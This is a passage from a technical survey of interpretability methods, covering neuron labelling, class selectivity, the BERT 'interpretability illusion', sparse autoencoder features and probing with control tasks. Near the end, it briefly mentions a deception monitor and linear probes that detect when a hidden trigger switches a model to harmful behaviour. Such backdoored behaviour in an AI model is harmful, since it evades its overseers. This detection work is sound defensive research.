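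The vocabulary can also change whether clearly labeled neurons are associated with higher or lower accuracy. The scene classifier was more accurate on pictures that activated neurons with high overlap with their labels (a correlation of 0.31). When Mu and Andreas repeated the analysis on a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, using individual words and word overlap as concepts, the correlation was −0.60. Simple word rules describe that model's clearly labeled neurons well, but such rules are a poor way to do the task.

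*Compositional Explanations* keeps only ten candidates at each step of its search, so it can miss the best formula. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) presents a search that is certain to find it, but the formula is still the best only for the chosen concepts and pictures. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, object that the threshold limits the labels to a neuron's highest activations. They divide its activations into several ranges and find a formula for each, so one neuron can have different labels at different activation strengths.

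More detailed labels are also harder for people to use. Ramaswamy and colleagues asked 100 people to find concepts in photographs. Participants recognized 72% of the concepts present when choosing from a list of 8, but only 57% when choosing from a list of 32. Most preferred explanations with no more than 32 concepts.

### Using any words as labels

In Broden, adding a concept means labelling pixels by hand. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) avoids this by using CLIP, a model trained on captioned pictures that can score how well any phrase fits any picture. The method scores every picture against every word in a list, records how strongly a neuron responds to each picture, and gives the neuron the word whose scores best match its responses. The pictures need no labels, so the analyst can choose them separately from the words.

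To check the names, Oikarinen and Weng used the output neurons of a classifier trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Each output neuron stands for one class, so its correct name is known. They measured how close each chosen word was in meaning to the correct name, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match:

| Pictures | Vocabulary | Closeness to the correct name |
|---|---|---|
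| ImageNet | Broden's concepts | 0.42 |
| ImageNet | 3,000 words | 0.42 |
| ImageNet | 10,000 words | 0.47 |
| ImageNet | 20,000 words | 0.53 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet's class names | 0.97 |
| Broden | 20,000 words | 0.39 |
| CIFAR-100 | 20,000 words | 0.37 |

Network Dissection scored 0.30 on the same neurons. The gain from 3,000 to 20,000 words is a real improvement, because a longer list can raise a neuron's highest score by chance, but chance wouldn't bring the names closer to the correct ones. The largest gain by far comes from a vocabulary that contains the exact answers, which nobody has for neurons inside the network.

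The choice of score mattered at least as much. With ImageNet's pictures and class names, the best of four scores gave 95.0% of the output neurons exactly the right name, while plain cosine similarity gave 15.9%. With the best score and the same names, accuracy was 70.5% on Broden's pictures and 46.2% on CIFAR-100's.

The earlier point that new labels can't make up for missing inputs has a partial exception. Oikarinen and Weng used CIFAR-100 pictures, which include no dogs or birds, and found the correct breed for 46 of 118 dog neurons and the correct species for 22 of 59 bird neurons. One heron neuron got its name from pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs. CLIP apparently rates some pictures as slightly more like a heron than others, and the neuron responds to the same resemblance. Network Dissection can't find labels this way, because its overlap is always zero for a concept that no picture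 shows. But most of the dog and bird neurons still got the wrong name, and the labels now depend on what CLIP learned as well as on the analyst's choices.

### The training classes as the category set

A classifier's own classes are an obvious alternative to a list of concepts, because the network learned to tell them apart and every training picture already has a class label. The class selectivity index from the first section uses these classes.

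Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, show that even on a single set of images, whether a neuron counts as a detector can depend on the measure. They studied AlexNet on the 721,536 ImageNet photographs that it classified correctly. One neuron had a class selectivity index of 0.92 for monarch butterflies, and 59 of the 60 pictures that excited it most showed a monarch. By both measures it is a monarch detector. But 72 of the 1,241 monarch pictures didn't activate it at all, and at the threshold that best separated monarchs from everything else, more than 99% of the pictures above it showed something else.

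Gale and colleagues conclude that the network has no object detectors in its hidden layers. But the proportion of false alarms among pictures above the threshold is as high as 99% in large part because fewer than one picture in 500 shows a monarch. The share of monarchs that activate the neuron at that threshold is 82 percentage points higher than the share of other pictures that do. If half the pictures in a dataset showed monarchs, no more than about 15% of those above the threshold would be false alarms. Whether the neuron is a good detector therefore depends on how common monarchs are in the pictures it is used on.

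Gale and colleagues also looked at the neurons that Network Dissection ranked highest for "bus" in three networks. None met the standard earlier researchers had set for a detector, which required three quarters of a neuron's top 60 pictures to show the same thing.

### Whether networks need class-selective neurons

Ablation can show whether a trained network relies on a selective neuron, but not whether the network had to develop selective neurons in the first place. For *Selectivity considered harmful*, Matthew Leavitt and Ari Morcos changed the training itself. They minimized

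loss = classification error − α × mean class selectivity index

so that a negative α penalizes selectivity and a positive α rewards it. With α at −1, a ResNet18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, had a mean selectivity of 0.22 instead of 0.35, and its accuracy *rose* from 51.6% to 53.6%. On CIFAR-10, they could cut selectivity to about a twentieth of its usual level and lose only around two percentage points of accuracy. Rewarding selectivity did much more damage. At α = 5, accuracy on Tiny ImageNet fell to about 25%.

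Leavitt and Morcos tested whether the penalty had only spread selectivity over several neurons, so that some direction, or combination of neurons, still tracked each class. They searched for the directions with the highest class selectivity and found that these, like single neurons, became less selective as the penalty grew, although the last two convolutional layers changed little by this measure.

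These results show that a network can classify well with few class-selective neurons, but an ordinary network may still use the ones it has. The scene classifier from the first section uses its bed neuron, and Zhou and colleagues found many other neurons that it uses. Removing one that responds to waterfalls cut accuracy on the waterfall class by 50%. For more than half of the neurons in the last convolutional layer, removing the neuron cut accuracy on at least one class by over 10%.

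With 365 classes, a drop of 50 percentage points in accuracy on one class lowers overall accuracy by only 0.14 points. The choice of accuracy measure can even reverse a correlation. Zhou and colleagues found that removing neurons with high class selectivity lowered overall accuracy less than removing other neurons did, but lowered accuracy on the worst-affected class more.

With 365 classes, at least one will nearly always do worse by chance when a neuron is removed. Zhou and colleagues therefore also removed random directions from the same layer, and the worst-hit class usually lost less accuracy than when they removed a neuron. In a separate test, they removed the ten neurons that mattered most for a class, one after another. Accuracy on that class fell by more than 40%, while removing random neurons made almost no difference.

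Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, found some neurons that mattered for most classes, some for only a few, and some for none. Listing the damage to each class from removing a neuron would distinguish these cases, while a single selectivity score might not.

Findings about selectivity also depend on how long the network has trained. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, followed ResNet-50 networks through 90 passes over ImageNet. Selectivity rose sharply during the first pass. In the early and middle layers, it then fell over the next few passes, and removing the most selective neurons did less harm later in training than at the start. Penalizing selectivity in these layers from the beginning made the finished network clearly less accurate, but applying the same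 penalty only after the first pass made little difference.

They conclude that many of the class-selective neurons in a trained network's early and middle layers are left over from a stage when the network needed them. In the last group of layers, however, neurons stayed highly selective, and throughout training, removing the most selective ones did more damage than removing random ones. Two neurons in the same network could therefore have the same class selectivity index even though the network can easily do without the one near the input and still relies on the one near the output.

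## The BERT neuron that meant something different in each text collection

Ramaswamy and colleagues changed the available labels along with the photographs. An earlier study, *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021), avoided this problem because its annotators could describe a neuron in any words they liked. The researchers ran four collections of sentences through BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, and found that the same neuron could seem to stand for something different in each collection.

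### Neuron 221

BERT puts a special marker in front of each sentence, and in the last layer this marker has 768 activations that depend on the whole sentence. Researchers often use these 768 numbers as a summary of the sentence, called its embedding. Bolukbasi and colleagues treated each number as a neuron and looked up the ten sentences that activated it most. They used 624,712 sentences in all, and neuron 221 gave these results:

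| Collection | Sentences | What neuron 221's top sentences have in common |
|---|---|---|
| Questions from the website Quora | 164,246 | They ask what a song means |
| Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset | 58,645 | They describe a past event and begin with its date |
| Novels | 198,085 | A character takes something out of a pocket, coat or briefcase |
| Random Wikipedia text | 203,736 | (no examples published) |

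An analyst who had only the Quora questions would probably have called this a neuron for song titles, and more Quora questions would have seemed to confirm it.

To find out how common this is, two annotators read each set of ten sentences and noted any property that several sentences shared, such as a topic or a length. Some sets contained the top sentences for a neuron, some the top sentences for a random direction, and some ten random sentences. The annotators knew which collection a set came from but not which of the three kinds it was.

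| Type of set | Number of sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed | Mean number of sentences that fit a pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% | 6.80 |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% | 6.89 |
| Ten random sentences | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% | 5.05 |

Neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections. This average is based on little data, since the 25 neuron sets include only five to eight from each collection.

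### Random directions as a baseline

A random direction gives each of the 768 neurons a random weight, so nobody would expect it to correspond to a concept. But the top ten sentences for random directions shared a pattern as often as those for neurons, and about as many of the ten fitted the pattern. So a clear pattern in a neuron's top sentences is very weak evidence that BERT uses that neuron for a concept. If Bolukbasi and colleagues had compared neurons only with random sentences, the gap between 80% for neurons and 14% for random sentences would have looked like strong evidence.

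This seems to conflict with the results for AlexNet, where randomly rotating the neurons reduced the number of concepts with a detector by 80%. But "neuron" probably refers to different things in the two studies. In BERT and similar models, each layer adds its output to a running total. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, point out that inside a layer, a nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which makes single neurons more likely to have meanings of their own. No such function acts separately on each number in the running total, so a concept could lie along any direction there. AlexNet's neurons are like those inside a layer, while neuron 221 is essentially one number in the running total. The BERT result is therefore weaker evidence against interpreting neurons inside layers than it first appears.

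### Why the patterns change

A similar mistake is possible in geography. Most people in the ten northernmost towns of Italy speak German, and the ten northernmost towns of Chile are in or near a desert. Someone who studied only Italy might conclude that "north" means German, and someone who studied only Chile that it means desert. These mistakes are possible because the countries are in different places and neighbouring towns are alike.

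Bolukbasi and colleagues argue that both conditions hold in BERT. The four collections occupy separate regions of the 768-dimensional space, and a linear classifier could identify with high accuracy which collection a sentence came from. For each neuron, they also compared the activations of the top ten sentences between pairs of collections. The two ranges overlapped in only 38% of cases. In the other 62%, all of one collection's top ten sentences activated the neuron more than any sentence from the other, so a top sentence in one collection could be unremarkable in another.

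To test whether the patterns arise because some sentences lie close together, the researchers measured how similar a direction's top sentences were to each other, and how similar each was to its nearest neighbours in the whole space. The two distributions overlapped more when annotators had found a pattern (a score of 0.026) than when they hadn't (0.010). This difference is very unlikely to be chance overall, though it could be in two of the four collections taken alone (p = 0.06 and 0.09). It doesn't measure how much of the patterns comes from sentences being close together.

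A few unusual sentences also rank in the top ten for many neurons. The 1% of Quora questions that lie farthest from the rest fill 48% of all top-ten places. One of them, about a Snoop Dogg lyric, is a top sentence for 56 neurons. Like the song questions for neuron 221, it contains a quoted title. But the patterns still changed between collections after Bolukbasi and colleagues removed the most distant 1%, or even 10%, of sentences, so outliers can't be the whole explanation.

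They also cite variation among the annotators as a cause. One annotator recorded 23 patterns in 40 sets, and another recorded 40 patterns in 25 sets. This variation probably matters less than the other causes, because the same annotators agreed on a pattern in only 14% of the random sets.

### Global, dataset-level and local concepts

Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish three ways in which a model might represent a concept:

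- A **global concept** becomes more common along some direction from any starting point. In June, days get longer as one travels north, whichever country one starts in.
- A **dataset-level concept** also has a direction, but only within the region that one collection occupies. Incomes rise towards the north in Italy and fall towards the north in England.
- A **local concept** forms clusters but has no direction. Ports lie close together along coasts, but no compass direction leads to more and more of them.

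They looked for the first two using words as stand-ins for concepts. For each neuron, they sorted a collection's sentences by activation, split the list into five equal groups, and counted how often a word appeared in each group. If the count rose at every step or fell at every step, they called the neuron-word pair monotonic. Five counts in random order would be monotonic 1.7% of the time. They tested 915 words that each appear at least 100 times in every collection.

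| Collections in which the pair must be monotonic | Share of pairs | Share that also go the same way in each |
|---|---|---|
| One | 22.7–29.6% | – |
| Two | 7.4–10.9% | 5.9–10.7% |
| Three | 3.0–4.2% | 2.4–3.7% |
| All four | 1.9% | 1.6% |

Most of these trends don't carry over from one collection to another, as we would expect if they reflect dataset-level concepts. The two collections drawn from Wikipedia agree most often, at 10.9%.

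The last row is more encouraging for people who want to interpret directions. With 768 neurons and 915 words, 1.6% is about 11,000 pairs. About five in six of the pairs that are monotonic in all four collections go the same way in all four, compared with the one in eight expected if the trends in different collections were unrelated. BERT therefore has some global directions, but they don't look much like "song titles". The words most often involved are quotation marks, "can", "is", "are" and "was", which suggests that many of these directions track grammar or the type of text. However, common words also have the least noisy counts, so this test would find them most easily.

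Top sentences are a poor way to find even a global concept, because a sentence usually involves several concepts and a direction may combine several too. If a direction combined ten concepts, each of its top ten sentences might illustrate a different one, and an annotator would see no pattern.

Dataset-level trends also appear in more recent work on the same model. *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) examines neurons that help identify text written by six AI generators. A neuron's activation can rise with word length for one generator and fall with it for another. But a core of 17 neurons recurs across generators, and an analyst could use these as a starting point for a detector that covers several generators.

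### Neurons that keep their meaning

The BERT study covers one small model, one position in each sentence, a few dozen directions and only the strongest activations. An informal look at layers 2 and 7 suggested the same problem. Bolukbasi and colleagues asked others to try different models and individual words.

Gurnee and colleagues did much of this with seven Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained small classifiers to recognize the language of passages from European Parliament proceedings, using a single neuron's activity. They then recorded the best neurons' activations on every token of larger text collections. One neuron was active on French text and almost nowhere else. An average over each passage would have hidden whether it responded only to French nouns, but checking every token let them rule that out.

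Ablation supported the label. In the 70-million-parameter model, removing one such neuron raised the loss on French by an average of 8% and left other languages nearly unaffected. In the largest model, which has more than forty times as many neurons, the increase was only 0.2%, perhaps because other neurons serve the same function. A neuron can evidently keep the same meaning across varied text even when removing it barely affects the model.

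The French neuron has exceptions, such as French names in English text. Gurnee and colleagues think it has a single meaning but say this is extremely difficult to prove, because a neuron might also respond to something so rare that no random sample would include it. Another neuron in their study identified the titles of scientific papers with an F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) above 0.95, yet titles made up less than half of its activations. Most of the rest were section headings, which barely affected the score because they are so rare among all the non-title tokens.

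Top examples can mislead even within one collection. A neuron in an early layer of the smallest model responds to many unrelated phrases, including "prime factors". When Gurnee and colleagues searched 10 billion tokens for its strongest activations, 16 of the top 20 came from German words that begin with "Schönhe". An analyst who read only those 20 would have described it as a very narrow German neuron. Gurnee and colleagues recommend a slightly safer check: averaging a neuron's activation for each word in the vocabulary. These averages showed that several neurons that had seemed to respond to athletes' names responded to words about a sport in general, and that the "hockey player" neuron was about Canada.

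### Reading the full range of activations

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study from the AI company Anthropic, tested labels across the full range of activations. It used a small one-layer language model and mostly examined features, which are directions that a second network (a sparse autoencoder) learns from the model's activations. One feature seemed to respond to Arabic script, a label that is unusually easy to check because a program can recognize Arabic characters without human judgement.

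Arabic script makes up 0.13% of all tokens but 81% of the tokens that activate the feature. That share is 98% for strong activations and only 25% for the weakest, so top examples alone would have made the feature look more specific to Arabic than it is. The feature is also inactive on some Arabic text, including the Arabic equivalent of "the", which activates a different feature. Across 40 million tokens, the correlation between the feature's activation and a score for Arabic script was 0.74.

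For features without such a simple test, Bricken and colleagues divided the range from zero to the maximum activation into 11 equal intervals and took examples from each. One of the researchers scored how well the examples fitted a single explanation, without knowing whether they came from a neuron or a feature. Scores above 8 meant that the unit was quite easy to interpret. The median was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, so the scorer couldn't even suggest an explanation for a typical neuron. By contrast, BERT's annotators found patterns for 80% of neuron sets, probably in part because they saw only top sentences.

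Using the full range doesn't solve the whole problem, because the range still comes from one collection. Oikarinen and colleagues recommend evaluating an explanation on data that wasn't used to write it, but the new data has to come from a different kind of source to reveal a mistake like "song titles".

One answer is to use a mixed collection of texts. Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, used the Pile, which combines books, code, academic papers and other text. Each of the 50 sets of top examples they checked came from at least two parts of the Pile, and typically from four. They also chose their neurons without using any text, by comparing each neuron's output weights with the model's representation of each word and picking neurons that push the model towards one particular word. They expect such neurons to behave more consistently, though they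 accept that the illusion could return if a neuron reached its maximum activation in only one type of text.

### Tests on newer models

In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, Karne (2026) tested whether features stay active when the text changes but its meaning doesn't. Karne used 300 sentences in English, Russian and Serbian, and features from Google's Gemma-3-27B that another language model had labelled from their top examples. Karne selected features that were active on both an English sentence and a reworded Russian version. These features were inactive on the Serbian version up to four times as often as on a reworded English one. The selection favours English and Russian, so four is an upper bound. The selection doesn't favour either Serbian alphabet, yet features were inactive on Serbian in Cyrillic letters up to 1.35 times as often as on the same words in Latin letters.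 This failure is milder than neuron 221's. The labels may well name the right concept, but someone who used such a feature to watch for violent content would miss more of it in Serbian.

van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, come closer to the original experiment. They had one language model describe features and another score how well each description predicted the feature's activations, and they repeated this on the Pile, web pages, Wikipedia and computer code. For one common score, the ten best-explained features on the Pile and on the web pages overlapped *less* than two random sets of ten would. But that score was just as unreliable when they drew a new sample from the same collection, so much of the instability is sampling noise. Bolukbasi and colleagues didn't compare two samples from one collection, and some of their neurons might have shown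 two patterns within Quora alone. The newer study also doesn't show features changing their meaning, since the descriptions stayed similar by automatic measures even when their scores changed a lot.

If a neuron really is polysemantic, no single label will describe it correctly, however carefully an analyst chooses the text. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) therefore sorts the examples that activate a neuron into groups by meaning, describes each group, and revises the descriptions after checking them against the neuron's activity. Together, these descriptions predict the neuron's activations better than a single description does.

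Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, instead specifies the text in advance. To find neurons for a Python construct such as the "for" loop, a program generates short pieces of code in which everything around the loop varies at the rates found in real Python files. Wilam subtracts each neuron's response to the word "for" in other roles, such as in a comment, and repeats the measurement with newly generated surroundings to see how much it varies by chance. On OpenCoder-1.5B, a language model for code, changing the proportions of the surrounding code typically shifted the results by 2.34 times that chance variation. A neuron's profile still depends on the text, but because the text is specified, another analyst can repeat the measurement on the same mixture or work out what a different one would give.

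## Probes that learn arbitrary categories as well as real ones

Probing starts with a category and uses a small classifier, called a probe, to look for it anywhere in a layer's activations, whereas the methods in the last two sections start with a unit and look for a category that fits it. Probes often score very well, but *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) showed that they can score almost as well on arbitrary categories.

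### How a probe works

Suppose an analyst wants to know whether a language model represents parts of speech. The analyst takes sentences in which people have labelled each word as a noun, verb and so on, runs them through the model with its weights fixed, and records one layer's activations for each word. The analyst then trains a probe on most of the sentences to predict each word's label from its activations, and measures the probe's accuracy on the rest. A linear probe computes one weighted sum of the activations for each label and picks the label with the highest sum. A multilayer probe has hidden neurons of its own, so it can learn more complicated rules.

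High accuracy shows that a probe can predict a word's part of speech from the network's activations, but the network itself may not sort words that way. If the activations identify the word, the probe can learn during training that "dog" is a noun and "the" is a determiner.

A probe's success at predicting a category also doesn't show that the network uses that category. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of the method, describes an experiment in which every training example had the same value of a linguistic property, so the property couldn't help the network with its task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the network's activations.

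### Random tags for words

Hewitt and Liang tested how much a probe can learn by itself, using ELMo, a language model from 2018, and text in which each word has one of 45 part-of-speech tags. For their control task, they gave each distinct word a random tag and kept that tag wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might always be tagged as a verb. They drew the random tags in proportion to how common the real ones are. Since the random tags have nothing to do with grammar, a probe can predict them only by identifying the word and remembering its tag.

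Probe selectivity is the accuracy on the real tags minus the accuracy on the random ones. (It has nothing to do with the class selectivity index, which describes a single neuron.) These are the results for ELMo's first layer:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Probe selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers | 97.3% | 93.2% | 4.2 |
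| Linear, squeezed through 10 numbers | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer with only 10 neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All five probes do about equally well on the real tags, so an analyst can't tell from that column that some of them can learn random tags nearly as well. Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 neurons to 10 lowered accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags and by 12 points on the random ones. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the probe during training, was the most popular way to keep probes simple, but it slightly lowered the selectivity of both multilayer probes.

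However, low selectivity doesn't prove that the category is missing from the activations. Hewitt and Liang also trained probes to find the word that each word depends on grammatically. For the control task, they randomly gave each distinct word one of three rules: always point to itself, to the first word in the sentence, or to the last. A probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the control. A simpler probe scored only 89.0% on the real task, and Hewitt and Liang accept that some grammatical information may need a more complex probe.

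### Why the ranking of layers changes

Earlier studies had found that probes predict parts of speech better from ELMo's first layer than from its second. Hewitt and Liang compared the two layers again, and added a version in which layers with random weights process ELMo's trained word vectors. With a linear probe, they got these results:

| Activations | Real tags | Random tags | Probe selectivity |
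|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained layers | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |
| ELMo's first layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo's second layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

A probe on the first layer is more accurate than one on the second, but less selective. Hewitt and Liang suggest that this is because the first layer is closer to the word vectors, so a probe can more easily identify the words there and predict the tags from them. A probe on the second layer is less able to do this but is nearly as accurate.

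Almost all of the reversal comes from the control task. Accuracy falls from the first layer to the second by 0.6 points on the real tags and 6.0 points on the random ones. This is good evidence that words are harder to identify in the second layer, but it doesn't show that the second layer represents parts of speech better. Hewitt and Liang leave that question open. On the task of finding grammatical links, even the ranking by selectivity depended on the probe. Selectivity was slightly higher in the first layer with the simpler probe (6.7 against 6.2), but higher in the second with the multilayer probe (1.4 against −1.0).

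### What the random tags leave out

The control task accounts for word identity, because a probe can use the word itself to predict either the real or the random tags. It doesn't account for other properties that go with parts of speech, such as spelling. Most English words that end in "-ly" are adverbs, and ELMo builds its word vectors from letters. Word endings can therefore help a probe predict the real tags but not the random ones, where "quickly" and "slowly" have unrelated tags. This raises the probe's selectivity, which would look like evidence of grammar even though the gain came from spelling.

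The untrained layers have learned nothing about how words combine, but a probe on them still has a selectivity of 20.6, about four fifths of the figure for ELMo's first layer. Most of the first layer's selectivity could therefore come from the word vectors alone.

It's also unclear, Belinkov notes, how to build such a control for a property of a whole sentence, because a test sentence rarely appears in the training data and so has no random label that the probe could have learned.

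### Objections from information theory

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda et al., 2020) argues that analysts should use the most accurate probe, however complex, rather than prefer simple or selective ones. It treats probing as estimating the mutual information between the tags and the activations. On average, no probe can predict the tags better than the activations allow, so each probe gives a lower bound on this information, and the most accurate probe gives the tightest bound.

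Pimentel and colleagues point out that, under the same approach, BERT's activations contain exactly as much information about any category as the sentence itself does. BERT almost certainly produces different activations for any two different sentences, so in principle someone could reconstruct the sentence from its activations. This applies equally to parts of speech and to whether the sentence contains an odd number of e's. As with the ugly duckling theorem, this measure of information gives no reason to prefer one category set to another.

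Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should study how *easily* a probe can extract a category, though they don't offer a way to measure ease. Belinkov describes one possible measure, the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who has the activations. This number depends on the probe's complexity as well as its errors.

Pimentel and colleagues also object to the control task. The ideal solution to the task is a lookup table that returns the tag each word had in training and guesses the most common tag for new words. Preferring selective probes therefore means preferring probes that are bad at memorizing, although learning a language involves a lot of memorizing. Random tags also remove ambiguity, since "love" can be a noun or a verb but always has the same random tag.

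Their alternative, the control function, keeps the real tags and degrades the activations. They replaced BERT's activations for each word with a vector from fastText, an older system that gives a word the same vector in every sentence, and measured how much information about the tag was lost. BERT's activations were more informative about parts of speech than fastText's vectors in only five of eleven languages, and by at most 9% of the total uncertainty about the tag. For grammatical relations such as subject and object, BERT's activations were more informative in all eleven, by up to 12%.

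Several of the estimated gains for parts of speech were negative. The true gains can't be negative, because BERT's activations identify the word and so contain all the information in the fixed vector. Pimentel and colleagues attribute the negative values to limited training data, so their estimates still depend on how well a probe learns.

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, use the same mathematics to defend Hewitt and Liang's distinction between what the activations encode and what the probe learns. They split a probe's loss into three parts:

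loss = H(T) − I(T; R) + KL

Here H(T) is the entropy of the tags, I(T; R) is the information that the activations R contain about them, and KL is the gap between the probe's predictions and the best possible ones. A low loss can come from informative activations or from a probe that has learned the task well, and the analyst can't tell which from the loss alone.

Zhu and Rudzicz also argue that control tasks and control functions are nearly equivalent ways to choose a probe. Their experiments support this only weakly, with rank correlations of 0.09 to 0.16 between the two criteria over more than 10,000 probe settings. They count this as agreement because two versions of the same criterion, one based on accuracy and one on loss, correlated about as weakly with each other (0.06 to 0.18). Their proof also assumes that the activations contain no information about the random labels. This assumption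 fails when each word has a fixed random label and the activations reveal the word.

### Probing an untrained network

An experiment with GPT-2, a language model from 2019, confirms that the activations matter. *Probing via Prompting* (Li, Cotterell and Sachan, 2022) repeated the random-tag test on the trained model and on a copy with random weights. It used two ordinary probes and a new method, prompting, which trains 200 artificial tokens instead of a classifier. These tokens go before the text and get the model itself to output the tag.

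| Method | Trained model, real tags | Trained model, random tags | Probe selectivity | Untrained copy, real tags | Untrained copy, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.3% | 74.5% | 19.8 | 13.1% | 7.7% |
| Multilayer probe | 94.0% | 69.6% | 24.4 | 47.9% | 45.7% |
| Linear probe | 89.6% | 48.8% | 40.8 | 38.8% | 35.8% |

Accuracy on random tags was lower with the untrained copy than with the trained model for every method, and for prompting it fell from 74.5% to 7.7%. This accuracy therefore doesn't measure only the probe's own ability to memorize, which would be about the same for both models. The two baselines also rank the methods differently. Prompting has the lowest probe selectivity, but it looks best when the baseline is the untrained copy, where it does barely better than always guessing the most common tag (12.6%).

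This is a serious problem for anyone who uses the control task to measure the probe alone. It matters less to an analyst asking whether word identity could explain a probe's success, because that answer should depend on how easily a probe can identify the word from the activations.

Researchers who use a random model as a baseline also have to choose which weights to randomize. Hewitt and Liang kept ELMo's trained word vectors and randomized only the layers above them, and a multilayer probe scored 97.1%. Li and colleagues randomized all of GPT-2, and a multilayer probe scored 47.9%. The experiments differ in other ways, but much of the gap is probably due to the word vectors. Randomizing the whole model can therefore make a trained layer look more impressive by comparison.

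### Refitting a probe after ablation

To test whether a network uses the information a probe detects, researchers often remove the probe's direction from the activations and measure how much worse the network does. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that this removal often leaves the information in place. Jiang trained small networks on artificial tasks that require keeping a running answer, such as whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even, or how many brackets are open. A new probe trained after the original probe's direction was removed was about as accurate as the original. For one network on the odd-or-even task, probe accuracy was 98.7% before the removal and 98.8% after.

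Jiang explains this with an example in which two numbers in the activations both encode the answer. Suppose the probe reads the first number and the analyst deletes it. The old probe fails, but a new one can read the second number. If the rest of the network reads the first number, its performance collapses, but if it reads the second, its performance doesn't change. Neither result shows whether the network depends on the answer, because the answer is still in the activations in both cases.

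Jiang therefore trained a probe, removed its direction, and repeated this until new probes did no better than chance or 100 of the 128 dimensions were gone. Removing a single direction had reduced performance by at most 4.9% on two of the tasks. Removing the whole set eliminated 78–98% of the networks' above-chance accuracy in nine of ten combinations of task and architecture, while removing the same number of random directions eliminated less than 4%. Stopping after one direction would have suggested that these networks hardly use the information the probe detects.

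One run on the odd-or-even task was an exception. After Jiang removed 23 directions, a new probe was only 51.4% accurate (chance is 50%), but the network still did the task well. It may have held the answer in a form that linear probes can't read.

A network may not be most sensitive to a probe's direction in the layer where the probe is most accurate. In a version of the language model Pythia-160M that Jiang trained to count brackets, the probe was most accurate in the last of 12 layers, but removing the probe's direction did the most damage four layers earlier.

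A probe can be useful even if the network doesn't use the information the probe detects, as with the deception monitor in the first section. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes linear probes that detected when a hidden trigger had switched a model to harmful behaviour. The probes separated triggered inputs from ordinary ones almost perfectly.

### Arbitrary categories that share the confound

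Barez and colleagues list control tasks among the standards that probing studies should meet. Many recent studies shuffle the labels among the examples, which is a simpler control than Hewitt and Liang's. In *Knowing Before Answering* (2026), probes for a three-class task scored 69–91% with the real labels and 33%, or chance, with shuffled ones.

Shuffling the labels can reveal errors in the procedure, but it can't rule out a confound. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) tests probes that predict whether a model's answer to a medical question is correct. Their scores fell from 0.71–0.77 to 0.49 when the labels were shuffled, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. This drop doesn't support the paper's conclusion that the probes detect correctness rather than some accidental pattern, because shuffling breaks the link between the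 labels and everything else. If the correct answers happened to be shorter, a probe that measured only length would also score above chance on the real labels and near chance on the shuffled ones.

Hewitt and Liang's control is a harder baseline to beat because the random tags still depend on the word. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, apply the same idea to a different confound. They had two language models reason step by step through questions from 25 tasks. They recorded the activations at each token of the reasoning and copied them into a second run in which the model had to answer immediately. They then used a linear probe to predict from the activations whether the second run would give the correct answer.

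Copies from early in the reasoning succeed more often than later ones, so a probe could do well just by working out a token's position. Mehrafarin and Konstas built two controls to test for this. The origin control gives all tokens at the same position one random label, so a probe can learn it only by recognizing positions. The within-position control shuffles the real labels among tokens at the same position, so each position keeps its exact success rate but nothing else predicts the label. The scores below are the probability that a probe ranks a random success above a random failure, averaged over the tasks:

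| Model | Real labels | Origin control | Within-position control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.615 | 0.552 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.796 | 0.599 | 0.532 |

The origin control shows that the probes can identify positions to some extent. But predicting from each position's success rate alone is only slightly better than chance, so position explains little of the probes' performance on the real labels. Selectivity against the within-position control averaged 0.284 for Llama and 0.263 for Qwen. It was positive for all 50 probes, though only 0.042 for one.

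Question difficulty, like position, is a possible confound. The within-position control mixes labels from easy and hard questions, so a probe that only detected easy questions would still outperform it. Shuffling the labels within each question would test for this.

Other studies look for confounds in the text itself. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares its probes with a classifier that uses only short letter sequences from the text, not the model's activations. *Excess Separability* (2026), which compares two sets of test items, requires both random labels and the strongest classifier an analyst can build from surface differences between the sets.

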